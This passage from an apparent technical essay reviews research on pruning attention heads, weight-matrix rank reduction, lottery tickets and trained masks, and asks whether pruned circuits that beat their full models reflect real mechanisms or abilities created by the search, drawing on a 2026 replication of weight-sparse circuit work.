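The conflict exists only because the small model is so limited. Its third input is zero on task A and never zero on task B, which identifies the task. A model that could multiply inputs together could use this to ignore U on task A and give it full weight on task B, with no error on either. Language models usually have much richer clues about the task, such as an instruction in the prompt. Interference can persist in them only if they failed to learn when to turn a component off, perhaps because the situation was rare in training.

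The harm to task B is also guaranteed only because training reached the lowest possible joint loss. At that point, no removal can lower the joint loss, so a removal that improves one task must worsen another. A real language model hasn't reached such a point. Benchmarks also measure accuracy, while pretraining minimises loss on a huge mixture of text. Removing a head could therefore help on arithmetic without noticeable harm elsewhere, or the harm could be spread over so much text that no single benchmark detects it.

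### A head that helps only with Swahili

Work on multilingual models comes closer to testing all three predictions. Training a model of fixed size on more languages eventually lowers its performance across them. Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, suspected that some heads specialise in patterns in particular languages and add noise in others. They tested this in XLM-R Base, a multilingual transformer with 144 heads, after training it further on English examples of two tasks. In one, XNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the other, it labels each word's part of speech.

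Held and Yang used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team, to allow for heads that compensate for one another. A head's Shapley value is the average change in accuracy from adding it to the heads already on, across all possible orders of adding the heads. Suppose there are only two heads, P and Q, and adding P raises accuracy by 1 point when Q is off but lowers it by 2 points when Q is on. P's Shapley value is then (1 − 2)/2, or −0.5 points.

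Each head's value can't feasibly be computed exactly for 144 heads, so the researchers estimated it from random samples in which at least half of the heads were on, using 512 development examples per language. They then removed every head whose value was negative with high confidence and tested the pruned model on separate examples.

On XNLI, removing four to nine heads per language raised accuracy by 1.59 points on average. Accuracy rose in all 15 languages, and the gain was significant in 12 of them under a paired test. The choice of heads mattered, since removing the same number at random usually lowered accuracy by several points.

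The largest single gain, on Chinese part-of-speech labels, warrants more caution. Removing 18 selected heads raised accuracy from 50.2% to 62.6%, but removing 18 random heads raised it to 55.3%, so about two fifths of the gain did not depend on knowing which heads were harmful. In seven of the 13 languages tested on this task, no head had a reliably negative value, so there were none to remove.

The fifth head in layer 6 fits the third prediction well. On XNLI, it had a positive value for Swahili and a strongly negative one for the other 14 languages. In one Swahili example, it linked the matching endings of "Mimi huishi" and "Ninaishi", two ways of saying "I live". Held and Yang suggest that it picks up an infrequent pattern in Swahili and mostly adds noise elsewhere. Their evidence is visual inspection and a count of how often the head attends to separator tokens, so its use in Swahili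 is still a hypothesis.

The results support the second prediction less well. Held and Yang also applied the set of heads chosen for English to every other language. In Swahili, accuracy fell from 63.4% to 63.3%, a difference of about five answers in a test set of 5,000. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads lowered it to 60.7%. If the layer 6 head does serve Swahili, either it contributes little to this task, or removing the other heads made up for its loss.

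### Memory heads and context heads

The harm from removing heads is much easier to see when a prompt contradicts something the model learned in training. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) gave models prompts that stated a false capital for a country and then asked for the capital. Some heads, which the paper calls memory heads, promoted the answer from training, while others, which it calls context heads, promoted the answer in the prompt.

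GPT-2 XL originally gave the remembered answer 59.2% of the time and the prompt's answer 40.8% of the time. Zeroing the heads that worked against the remembered answer raised its share to 97.9% and cut the share of the prompt's answer to 0.6%. Zeroing the heads that worked against the prompt's answer had a weaker effect, raising its share to 68.9% and cutting the share of the remembered answer to 27.5%.

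This resembles the small model with tasks A and B, because nothing in the prompt indicates whether GPT-2 XL should answer from the prompt or from memory. The two answers compete, so a gain for one is almost always a loss for the other. Whether the change is an improvement depends on what the user wants. A system that answers questions from recently retrieved documents should rely on the prompt, but a system given prompts with planted falsehoods should rely on memory.

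The first prediction also faced a harder test here than in most such studies. Jin and colleagues chose the heads using the capitals dataset and then tried the same heads on other kinds of facts. These are the results for GPT-2 XL when they favoured memory:

| Questions about | Remembered answer, intact model | Remembered answer, heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 59.2% | 97.9% |
| Capitals, in longer passages | 47.2% | 93.3% |
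| Official languages | 42.2% | 74.4% |
| Countries of cities | 37.2% | 50.9% |
| Continents of countries | 41.5% | 53.1% |

The effect carries over to every dataset, but it is only about a third as large for countries and continents as for capitals. Some of the heads may therefore be specific to the kind of fact or to the wording of the question.

Across eight models, removing heads that worked against the prompt's answer also raised recall on open-domain questions with retrieved passages by an average of 6.2%. Jin and colleagues note that these heads may have other functions and that they didn't explore how removing them affects the models' other abilities. To resolve the conflicts, they usually removed about 5% of all heads, or 60 in GPT-2 XL, which leaves more room for side effects than removing three.

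More recent evidence suggests that labels such as "memory head" may not be stable. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues (2025) found that memory heads and context heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict between memory and context changes slightly. Intervening on a single head may then not reliably push the model towards either source. Anyone who claims to know what else a removed component does should therefore test that claim on several kinds of prompt.

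### Mathematics and the best of many removals

In *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025) removed single heads from four models and tested the pruned models on 500 mathematics problems. They are a different team from the one behind the twelve results above. Their most striking example is a gain of 16 percentage points on counting and probability, but that category has only 38 problems, so the gain is about six more correct answers. They also chose this removal as the best of many using the same problems they scored it on. Their charts of gains for each subject likewise compare the best removal with the intact model, which will nearly always show a gain.

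Stronger evidence could come from the second part of the study, which has separate training and test questions. The team trained a selector to predict which head to remove for each question. The selector picks N heads, and the model answers the question N times, each time with a different one of them removed. The score, Pass@N, counts a question as solved if at least one of the N answers is right.

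Removing heads can raise Pass@N even if every reduced model is worse than the intact one. Suppose the intact model solves six out of ten problems and gives the same answers when it tries again. Two reduced models that solve only five each could solve eight between them if they fail on mostly different problems, so their Pass@2 would be higher. Someone would still have to recognise the right answer, and Pass@N assumes they always can.

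At N = 1, where the score is ordinary accuracy, the method also scored higher. However, the reduced models always gave their most probable answer, while the intact model sampled its answers with some randomness, which may explain part of the difference. A fairer comparison would have both give their most probable answer.

In several of the models, however, removing head 3 in the first layer brought accuracy close to zero. The team did not investigate why.

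### Code models that improve and then collapse

Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, studied how removing more and more attention heads affects StarCoder2, a family of models for writing code, on small completion tasks in Java. They trained a classifier to predict from the heads' attention patterns whether the model's next token would be right. They then ranked the heads by their influence on the classifier and zeroed them in increasing numbers.

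Each test used 1,000 cases that the model had originally got right and 1,000 that it had got wrong. The best result was a net gain of 271 right answers, when the largest model predicted the end of a line. For completing text strings, the best net gain was 112, in the smallest model.

On this balanced sample, 271 extra correct answers raise accuracy from 50% to 63.6%. In normal use, the gain depends on how often the model is already right. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the removal corrects 350 answers and loses 79. If the model is normally right 80% of the time, the removal would correct 35% of the remaining 20%, gaining 7.0 points, and lose 7.9% of the 80%, or 6.3 points. The net gain would be only 0.7 points, because such a model normally makes far fewer mistakes than the balanced sample contains.

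Performance collapsed once enough heads were removed. In the smallest model, which has 720 heads, this took 100 to 400 removals, depending on the task and on which end of the ranking the heads came from. Every answer was then wrong, including those that had been right before. Zeroing random heads produced a more gradual decline.

Katzy and colleagues suggest that several circuits in the model compete to produce the answer. Removing a few heads would settle the competition, while removing many would eventually break the last working circuit. They present this as a conjecture that needs more research. Harmful heads alone may not explain the improvement, because accuracy rose at first whether they removed heads that the classifier associated with wrong answers or with right ones. The ranking seems to find heads that matter without showing whether they help or hurt.

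### Removing part of a weight matrix

Interference could also lie inside a component that is useful overall. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, looked for it by simplifying individual weight matrices, using a method they call layer-selective rank reduction, or LASER. Any matrix W is a sum of simple pieces,

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one direction in the input, vᵢ, and writes one direction in the output, uᵢ, with strength σᵢ. LASER keeps the k strongest pieces and deletes the rest, without retraining. The researcher has to choose the type of matrix, the layer and the share of pieces to keep.

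Sharma and colleagues made that choice on 20% of each dataset and reported results on the other 80%. On CounterFact, a set of questions about facts, the accuracy of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, rose from 13.1% to 24.0%. Across three models and eight datasets, accuracy rose in 22 of 24 cases, stayed the same in one and fell by 0.1 points in one. The largest gains usually came from treating MLP blocks in later layers, while treating early layers the same way tended to do harm.

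In six of those 22 cases, the loss got worse even though accuracy improved. When GPT-J inferred a person's gender from a short biography, its accuracy rose from 70.9% to 97.5%, but its loss also rose, from 3.86 to 4.20. Accuracy and loss can diverge, as accuracy and logit difference can, because accuracy depends only on which answer ranks first.

LASER also made GPT-J slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. When the reduction was in an MLP block's input matrix, the model's perplexity on its training data (the exponential of its average loss per token) rose from 4.8 to 5.0, which is an increase in loss of about 0.04 nats per token. This increase is small, but it applies to all the text the model was trained to predict, whereas the gain applies to a narrow set of questions.

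Sharma and colleagues studied what the deleted pieces do, using questions that GPT-J answered correctly only after the reduction. The intact model had mostly answered these with common words such as "the" or "of". When they instead kept the weak pieces of the matrix and deleted the strong ones, the model gave either common words or wrong answers of the right kind, such as the wrong language for a question about someone's mother tongue. They suggest that the strong and weak pieces push the model towards different answers, and that this conflict produces a common word.

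Accuracy improved most on questions about facts that appear rarely in the training data. One possible explanation is that the deleted pieces help on ordinary text, where "the" and "of" are often the right next word, but outweigh weakly learned facts. That would fit both the gain and the rise in perplexity, but Sharma and colleagues didn't test whether the same pieces are responsible for both. They leave open why the weaker pieces accumulate wrong answers during training and why the effect is concentrated in later MLP blocks.

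## How much performance choosing a subnetwork can create

Choosing which parts of a network to keep is a way of training it, so a pruned subnetwork found by searching over thousands or millions of parts may be able to do things the full model could not. When a researcher removes only three heads, it is roughly right to say that the full model could already do whatever the subnetwork does, and that pruning only removed parts that interfered.

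Suppose five connections carry the same signal to a neuron, with random weights of 0.83, −0.61, 0.37, −0.22 and 0.14. Together they multiply the signal by 0.51. If the task needs a multiplier of 0.75, keeping only the first, fourth and fifth connections gives that. If it needs −0.47, keeping only the second and fifth does. Pruning can therefore have the same effect on the neuron as training, without changing any of the remaining weights.

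Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss of the network f(x; θ). A mask search keeps θ fixed and chooses a mask m of zeros and ones to lower the loss of f(x; m ⊙ θ), where ⊙ multiplies each weight by its entry in the mask. Both methods learn from examples and can use gradient descent. Interpretability researchers took much of the mask-search method from research on pruning. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) traces the search for circuits made of individual weights back to the lottery ticket hypothesis.

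### The lottery ticket hypothesis

Engineers have long been able to delete more than 90% of a trained network's weights without losing accuracy, but the remaining small networks were hard to train from scratch. Frankle and Carbin (2018) proposed in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that some small networks train well if they keep their original starting weights.

Suppose a dense network, one with all its connections, starts from random weights θ₀. During training it reaches its lowest validation loss at iteration j, with test accuracy a. According to the hypothesis, there is a mask m such that m ⊙ θ₀, trained alone with the mask fixed, reaches its lowest validation loss at iteration j′ with test accuracy a′, where

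j′ ≤ j,  a′ ≥ a,  and ‖m‖₀ ≪ |θ|

Here ‖m‖₀ is the number of weights kept and |θ| is the total. The small network therefore learns at least as fast and scores at least as well. Frankle and Carbin call it a winning ticket, and they find one as follows:

1. Give the network random starting weights θ₀.
2. Train it.
3. Prune the trained weights that are closest to zero.
4. Rewind the remaining weights to their values in θ₀.
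5. Retrain them, holding the pruned weights at zero.

Repeating the cycle and pruning a little each time gives smaller tickets than pruning once. The tickets often beat the dense network. These are the largest gains, each averaged over five runs:

| Network | Task | Weights kept | Gain in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenet | handwritten digits (MNIST) | 13.5% | 0.3 points |
| Conv-2 | small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 4.6% | 3.4 points |
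| Conv-4 | small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 11.1% | 3.5 points |
| Conv-6 | small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 26.4% | 3.3 points |

The gains are slightly overstated, since each comes from the pruning level that did best on the test set. The starting weights mattered too. When Frankle and Carbin kept Lenet's masks but drew new random starting weights, accuracy fell below the dense network's after much less pruning than with the original weights.

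### Pruning as regularisation

Winning tickets beat the dense network only after retraining, and with retraining, pruning can help for a reason unrelated to interference between tasks. It can act as regularisation, which is any restriction that stops a network from fitting chance patterns in its training examples. A pruned network has fewer weights with which to fit those patterns.

Frankle and Carbin's results fit this explanation. By the end of training, nearly all their networks got every training example right, but the tickets did better on the test set, so the gap between their training and test accuracy was smaller. Regularisation may not fully explain the improvement, because the tickets also learned faster. Pruning also added to the benefit of dropout, another regulariser. Dropout raised the accuracy of the three photograph networks by 2.1, 3.0 and 2.4 points, and pruning then raised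 it by as much as another 2.3, 4.6 and 4.7 points.

Language models show a similar pattern. *Pruning Pre-trained Language Models Without Fine-Tuning* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier work by Liang and colleagues on "super tickets". These are subnetworks of BERT, an older transformer, that outperform the full model after fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled examples for a task. As Liang and colleagues pruned more, the subnetworks first improved and then got worse.

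After retraining, a good score may not depend on keeping the right parts. In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) removed heads and MLP blocks from BERT for as long as it kept 90% of its score on a task, and called what remained the "good" subnetwork. They then built a "bad" subnetwork of the same size, mostly from the parts they had removed, and fine-tuned both from the pretrained weights.

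Across nine tasks, the bad subnetworks averaged 0.67, close to the 0.68 of an older type of language model trained in full. Random subnetworks mostly matched the good ones, which usually scored slightly below the full model. The heads that survived in the good subnetworks also varied from run to run. When only the random starting values of the output layer changed, agreement between runs was between 0.15 and 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Prasanna and colleagues used the same examples to find and test the subnetworks, so they did not expect them to generalise.

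*Double-Scoring* (2026) distinguishes masks that work on untrained weights ("strong tickets") from masks that work only after training ("weak tickets"). Random masks generally did badly on untrained weights, but after training they could reach accuracies comparable to those of other sparse networks.

### Masks on weights that nobody trained

A frozen circuit isn't retrained, so the more relevant question is how much a mask can improve performance by itself. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) reached this question in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* by asking why pruned weights should be set to zero. Their networks did worse when they held pruned weights at their starting values instead. They suspected that pruning mostly selects weights that training was already moving toward zero, so setting them to zero completes that movement.

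To test this, Zhou and colleagues zeroed only those pruned weights that had moved towards zero during training and left the other pruned weights at their starting values. This worked as well as ordinary pruning when they pruned few weights, and better when they pruned many. Zeroing the weights that had moved away from zero did worse than zeroing the same number at random. They concluded that masking is a form of training.

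Zhou and colleagues then applied masks to networks whose weights were still random. Such a network gets about 10% of MNIST digits right, which is chance. Keeping only the weights that had grown large in a trained copy raised this to nearly 40%. Keeping only those whose sign had also stayed the same in training gave about 80%, and replacing each remaining weight with a constant of the same sign gave 86%. The researchers call these masks supermasks. Finally, they trained the masks by gradient descent.

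| Network | Best mask from a simple rule | Best trained mask | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 86.3% | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Conv-2 | 37.4% | 66.3% | 69.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Conv-4 | 39.7% | 72.5% | 75.4% |
| CIFAR-10, Conv-6 | 41.0% | 76.5% | 78.3% |

The trained masks score within three points of trained weights in every comparison, and slightly higher on MNIST. These figures benefit from using the best pruning level and, in most of the networks, from scaling up the surviving weights to make up for the missing ones. Mask training can also overfit, as weight training can, and on Conv-4 and Conv-6 it overfitted so much that Zhou and colleagues had to stop early.

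Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, extended this to ImageNet, a much harder set of labelled photographs. Their algorithm, edge-popup, gives every weight a score and runs the network with only the top-scoring k% of weights in each layer. After each batch, the score s of the weight w from neuron u to neuron v changes as follows:

s ← s − α · (∂L/∂Iᵥ) · w · Zᵤ

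where Zᵤ is u's output, Iᵥ is v's total input, L is the loss and α is the step size. The product w · Zᵤ is what the connection delivers, so the score rises when delivering it would lower the loss. Weights outside the top k% also receive updates and can return. Apart from the step size, this is the same formula that edge attribution patching uses for a connection, with zero as the replacement value and lower loss as the metric. Edge-popup applies it over and over while the mask changes.

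A subnetwork containing 30% of the random weights in a Wide ResNet-50, an image classifier with 69 million weights, reached 73.3% accuracy on ImageNet. That matches the accuracy of a trained ResNet-34, which has about as many weights as the subnetwork, but a trained Wide ResNet-50 scores 78.1%. Within each layer, the random weights all had the same size and differed only in sign. When the weights were drawn from a bell curve instead, the subnetwork scored 68.0%.

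By the standards of circuit research, this subnetwork far outperforms its full model, because the full random network gives random answers. But the subnetwork doesn't explain how the random network classifies photographs, because the search created that ability by choosing which weights to keep.

### Why a large random network contains good subnetworks

Ramanujan and colleagues attribute their results to the number of subnetworks available. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was highest when they kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, and the number of possible subnetworks is greatest at 50%. Accuracy also rose when they made the networks wider but kept the same number of weights in the subnetwork, which increased only the number of subnetworks to choose from.

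Theorists have since proved that good subnetworks must exist in large enough random networks. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues, 2025) credits the first proof to Malach and colleagues in 2020. *A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets* (2026) states the result this way: pruning a random network of depth 2ℓ and width of order d⁵ℓ² can approximate any feed-forward network of depth ℓ and width d. Pensia and colleagues reduced the required width to order d log(dℓ), still with twice the depth, according to *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026). For a target network of width 100 and depth 3, ignoring constants, the required width falls from 90 billion to about 570.

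The improvement follows from the arithmetic of the five-connection example. Five connections have 32 subsets, and each extra connection doubles that number, so the best subset's sum gets closer to the target very quickly. *Quantization vs Pruning* (2025) summarises results of this type with the rule that a random network with m weights contains an approximation, with error ε, of any target network with about m / log₂(1/ε) weights. For an error of one in a thousand, the random network has to be about ten times the size of the target, up to a constant factor.

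Otsuka and colleagues proved a version for attention. A head uses its query and key matrices (which determine where it attends) only as a product, so pruning two random matrices can approximate that product. The same holds for the matrices that determine what the head outputs. Approximating an attention layer with H heads and input size d requires a random layer whose key and value vectors have a size of order d · log(H d^(3/2)). The result extends to whole transformers without normalisation layers, so it does not apply directly to GPT-2 and similar models, which have them.

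These theorems prove that a subnetwork exists, but not that a search will find it. They also concern masks over individual weights, which allow far more possible subnetworks than masks over whole heads.

### Masks over frozen language models

A mask search works much better on pretrained weights than on random ones. Jiang and colleagues froze BERT, trained a score for each of the 85 million weights in its main body, and kept the half with the highest scores. On MNLI, which tests the same judgements about pairs of sentences as XNLI, the masked model was right 85.7% of the time, compared with 84.5% for full fine-tuning, which changes every weight.

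The 84.5% belongs to a fine-tuned model. Pretrained BERT had never learned to give MNLI's labels, so the result compares two ways of training BERT for a task and doesn't show that pretrained BERT had a hidden ability. The comparison is also uneven, because Jiang and colleagues obtained the 85.7% with knowledge distillation, in which the masked model also learns to match a teacher model's outputs, but list the 84.5% as ordinary fine-tuning. When they kept only 10% of the weights, distillation raised accuracy from 82.5% to 83.7%, a gain of 1.2 points, which equals the masked model's lead over the fine-tuned model.

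More recent work starts from a stronger baseline. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Large Language Models with Mask Fine-Tuning*, first fine-tuned four language models in full and took the best version of each. They then froze it and trained a mask on the same data, removing 10% of the weights in a group of four layers. On IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, two of the models scored as follows:

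| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Best fine-tuned model | 59.6 | 70.3 |
| The same model with more fine-tuning | 57.5 | 68.5 |
| With a random mask | 58.8 | 64.5 |
| With a trained mask | 65.6 | 76.8 |

The trained masks raised the score in all 24 combinations of model and benchmark, and random masks lowered it in all 24. The gains were largest on IF-Eval and small elsewhere, such as 0.5 points on grade-school mathematics for both Llama models. Zhang, Bai and colleagues chose the layers for each type of task in a pilot study, which may have inflated the gains if the pilot used the same benchmarks. The baseline had a similar advantage, though, because it was taken from the best point of its own training run.

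This result is the closest of these to a circuit that outperforms its full model, because the weights are frozen and the masked model is compared with the same model unmasked. One explanation is that the removed weights were hurting performance. Another is that learning the mask was a further form of training. Setting a weight to zero changes the model's output slightly, and gradient descent can select the changes that help on the task even if no single weight was hurting performance. A comparison with random masks can't distinguish these explanations, because under both, the choice of weights matters.

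*Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) shows how much the choice of subnetwork can affect accuracy in compression, where the aim is a smaller model rather than a better one. Pruning Llama-2-7B by a rule that needs no training gave a mean accuracy of 59.4%. Training a small add-on on 120 million tokens of text to repair the damage raised this to 63.0%. Training only the mask, on 30 million tokens with the weights frozen, gave 64.8%. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning* (2025) applies this kind of mask to models that handle both images and text.

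### Counting the choices

The number of masks a search could have returned gives a rough idea of how much it could have learned from its prompts. To choose k parts out of n, a search needs at most

log₂ (n choose k) bits

where (n choose k) is the number of different sets of k parts.

| Choice | Possible masks | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 672 heads | 50 million | 26 |
| 30 of 10,000 nodes | 4 × 10⁸⁷ | 291 |
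| half of BERT's 85 million weights | about 2^(85 million) | 85 million |

The first row describes the largest removal that Nguyen, Bair and Kolter could make in Llama-3.2-3B. The second describes a circuit of only 30 neurons in a medium-sized network, but it holds about eleven times as much information.

Bits matter because each one gives the search room to fit the accidents of its prompts. Zhang, Bai and colleagues use a standard bound that makes this precise. With probability at least 1 − δ,

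true error ≤ error on the search prompts + √( (C + ln(1/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) )

where n is now the number of prompts and C is the length of the mask's description. For a choice among M masks, C can be ln M, which is the number of bits times 0.693. The last term limits how far the search can flatter its own result. With δ = 5%, it comes to:

| Search prompts | 3 of 672 heads | 30 of 10,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|
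| 100 | 32 points | no limit |
| 2,000 | 7 points | 23 points |
| 10,000 | 3 points | 10 points |

With 100 prompts, the bound for the 30-node circuit is over 100 percentage points, so it does not rule out even that such a circuit could get every search prompt right and be useless on new ones. The bound applies to accuracy, which has a fixed range, but not to logit difference, where a few extreme prompts can raise the average by any amount.

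These are worst cases. Masks that differ by one node behave almost identically, so a search has fewer truly different options than the number of possible masks. *No Free Prune* (Kumar, Luo and Sellke, 2024) gives a more exact measure, a pruned network's effective number of parameters, which is roughly the number of weights it keeps plus the information its mask carries about the data. In bits, that information is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible masks, and it is zero for a mask drawn at random.

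Suppose a network has a million weights and a mask keeps 5% of them. The pruned network has only 50,000 weights, but the mask can also carry up to about 286,000 bits of information. Kumar and colleagues use this to explain why researchers have struggled to find winning tickets without first training the dense network: the mask has to contain what the network learns during that training.

### An ability found or an ability built

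A search can have room to overfit without overfitting. The mask for half of BERT could hold more than 200 bits for every MNLI training example, far too many for the bound to be informative, yet the masked model still did well on examples outside the training set. Held-out examples therefore cannot settle whether the full model had the ability. They can reveal that a mask did well only by chance, but a mask that has learned the task will pass, just as a trained network would.

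One useful control is to run the same search on a model that cannot have the ability. (Another is to keep the model and search for a subnetwork that performs a nonsense task.) In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) trained masks over BERT's neurons and a new output layer on three language tasks. They then repeated the search after resetting BERT's main body to random weights, and again after also resetting its word embeddings.

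| Task | Pretrained BERT | Main body reset | Everything reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech labels | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Grammatical structure | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Names of people, places and organisations | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |

The search reached 93.4 on part-of-speech labels with BERT's pretrained layers and 87.5 with random layers, so the 93.4 alone is not strong evidence that BERT's layers encode grammar. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so the embeddings and the new output layer can get most labels right without pretrained layers. The result for grammatical structure is better evidence, because the pretrained layers add 32.6 points there.

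Cao and colleagues also limited the search to one on/off switch for each of BERT's 72 main weight matrices. With only those switches and the output layer to adjust, accuracy stayed high on part-of-speech labels and grammatical structure. Because 72 switches leave little room to build a parser, the pretrained weights must already have held most of the information about grammar. But this does not establish that BERT uses the same subnetwork to fill in missing words, the task it was trained on.

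## Testing whether the search has fitted the task metric

To find out how far a search has fitted its metric, a researcher has to experiment on the circuit and on the search that produced it, because counting masks shows only how far the search could have fitted the metric. Many of the experiments below come from a 2026 replication of work on transformers with very few nonzero weights. They need little more than the original search code.

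### Models trained to have small circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make circuits easier to find by training transformers on Python code with nearly all the weights forced to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, and they reduced the number kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron in such a model has only a few connections, so it is easier to trace what it does.

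They then looked for circuits on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The units of these circuits are much finer than attention heads. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside a head, or a single point where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. The search works as follows:

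1. Give every node an adjustable number between −1 and 1. If the number is positive, the node computes as usual. Otherwise, hold the node at its average value over the training text.
2. Run the task prompts and compute L = task loss + c·k, where k is the number of nodes kept and c is the price of keeping one.
3. Adjust the numbers by gradient descent to lower L, treating the on-off switch as a smooth curve so that it has a usable slope.
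4. Find the smallest k that reaches a target loss, usually 0.15.
5. Fit a scale and a shift to the circuit's logits.

A loss of 0.15 corresponds to a typical probability of 86% on the right answer. L doesn't depend on the full model's output, so a circuit that beats the full model does better in the search than one of the same size that matches it. The researchers also tuned the search settings with 256 pruning runs for each model-task pair, which gave them more opportunities to fit the metric.

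Step 5 rescales the circuit's logits, which can improve its score without changing its answers. Suppose a circuit has a logit difference of 1.0 on every prompt, which gives a loss of 0.31 on the choice between the two answers. Multiplying its logits by 3 triples the logit difference and lowers the loss to 0.05, but the circuit still chooses the same answers. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues added this step because their pruned models were often badly calibrated, and they say it is unclear whether it is principled in general. A fair comparison would rescale the full model's logits in the same way.

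Their main claim is that circuits in sparse models are about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with comparable pretraining loss. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. They also report that the circuits are necessary, since ablating a circuit's few nodes from the full model severely damages performance on the task.

The researchers' best evidence that a circuit reflects the full model comes from a task about closing nested lists. The circuit measures nesting depth by averaging a bracket signal over all the text so far. If the full model works the same way, a long list should dilute the average, so that the model treats a nested list as flat and writes one closing bracket instead of two. The unpruned model did make this mistake. The search had not rewarded the circuit for predicting errors, so a good fit to the metric can't easily explain why it predicted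 this one. But this is only one circuit, and the researchers had also simplified it by hand.

They concede that mean ablation is an imperfect test of faithfulness, but argue that pushing a model into unusual states "should harm performance much more often than it helps", so the test is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. That is plausible for ablations chosen at random, but a search over thousands of nodes can find the rare combinations that help.

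### The replication

In February 2026, Drori, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program, published *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*. Drori trained two-layer sparse models on a collection of simple stories and pruned them for three tasks:

| Task | Example | What the model must predict |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | "when leo ran to the beach, he" | the pronoun that matches the name |
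| Simplified IOI | "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him" | the pronoun that matches the first name |
| Questions | "why do you want that key?" | a question mark or a full stop |

The original finding mostly held up. All three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on the first two tasks, and two of the three did on the last. The circuits also looked interpretable.

Drori used zero ablation for most of the project because it usually gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation. A commenter on the post reported generally finding the opposite. Drori later thought that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, although the pronoun circuit would then have needed about 100 nodes. Because of this difference, all the results below are evidence about a close variant of the original method, and they may overstate the original's problems.

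### A task that makes no sense

Drori kept the pronoun prompts but changed the answers. The "right" token became "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which means the circuit typically gave the "right" token a probability above 95%.

The full model presumably assigns "when" almost no probability in that position, so the circuit far outperforms it on the task metric at something the full model never learned to do. The search created this ability, just as searching for supermasks creates abilities in random networks.

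The search needed only about 10 nodes to reach a similar loss on the ordinary pronoun task. This gives some reassurance about the 10-node circuit, because the real task was easier for the search than the invented one. A 30-node pronoun circuit with the same loss would not give that reassurance.

A repeat of the test should keep the same prompts, ablation rule and search settings, and change only the target tokens. It should compare the real and nonsense tasks at several circuit sizes. Both tasks should get the same number of search runs, since the best of 100 runs on the real task will tend to beat a single run on the nonsense task even if the tasks are equally hard.

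Drori's version gives the search a fairly easy task, because the model already distinguishes male names from female ones and the search only had to connect that distinction to new outputs. Assigning "is" and "when" to the ten names at random would remove most of this help. If the search still succeeded with few nodes, the task score would be very weak evidence about what the full model does.

### Comparing activations before and after pruning

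A researcher can also run the same prompts through the circuit and the full model and compare their internal activations. This requires no new search.

In one pronoun circuit, a single attention head carries information about the name to the end of the prompt. In the full model, the head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit contains none of the nodes that determine where the head attends, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the search kept only the head's channels that have large values on names and very small values on other words, so an average over the whole prompt contains little besides the name.

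A reader of the circuit diagram would conclude that the model doesn't need to locate the name. To check this, one could force the head to attend evenly in the full model. If the model then fails, the head's attention pattern is part of the mechanism and the circuit has left it out.

Drori also found nodes whose activations meant something different after pruning:

| Node | In the circuit | In the full model |
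|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, node 1651 (IOI) | negative on female names | positive on male names |
| Layer 1, attention output 244 (IOI) | on the last token, shows the gender of the first name | on the last token, does not depend on the first name |
| Layer 1, MLP output 1455 (questions) | separates questions from statements | does not separate them |

The change in node 1651 may be less serious than it looks. If the node is near zero for the other gender in each case, its value is higher for male names than for female names both before and after pruning, and only the baseline has moved. The other two cases are harder to dismiss, because a component that carries no information about the answer in the full model can't be helping that model choose it, whatever the component does in the circuit.

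Drori chose these examples and doesn't report how common such changes are. A researcher could measure this by recording every node in the circuit at the tokens where it matters, then counting how many nodes separate the two answers in both the circuit and the full model.

### Many seeds, and prompts on which two rules disagree

In the IOI prompts that Drori used for pruning, the two names always had opposite genders. A circuit can solve such prompts by either of two rules, and only same-gender prompts tell them apart:

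| Prompt | Right answer | Match the first name | Take the opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|---|
| "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" | him | him | him |
| "when leo went to the shop, alex urged" | him | him | her |

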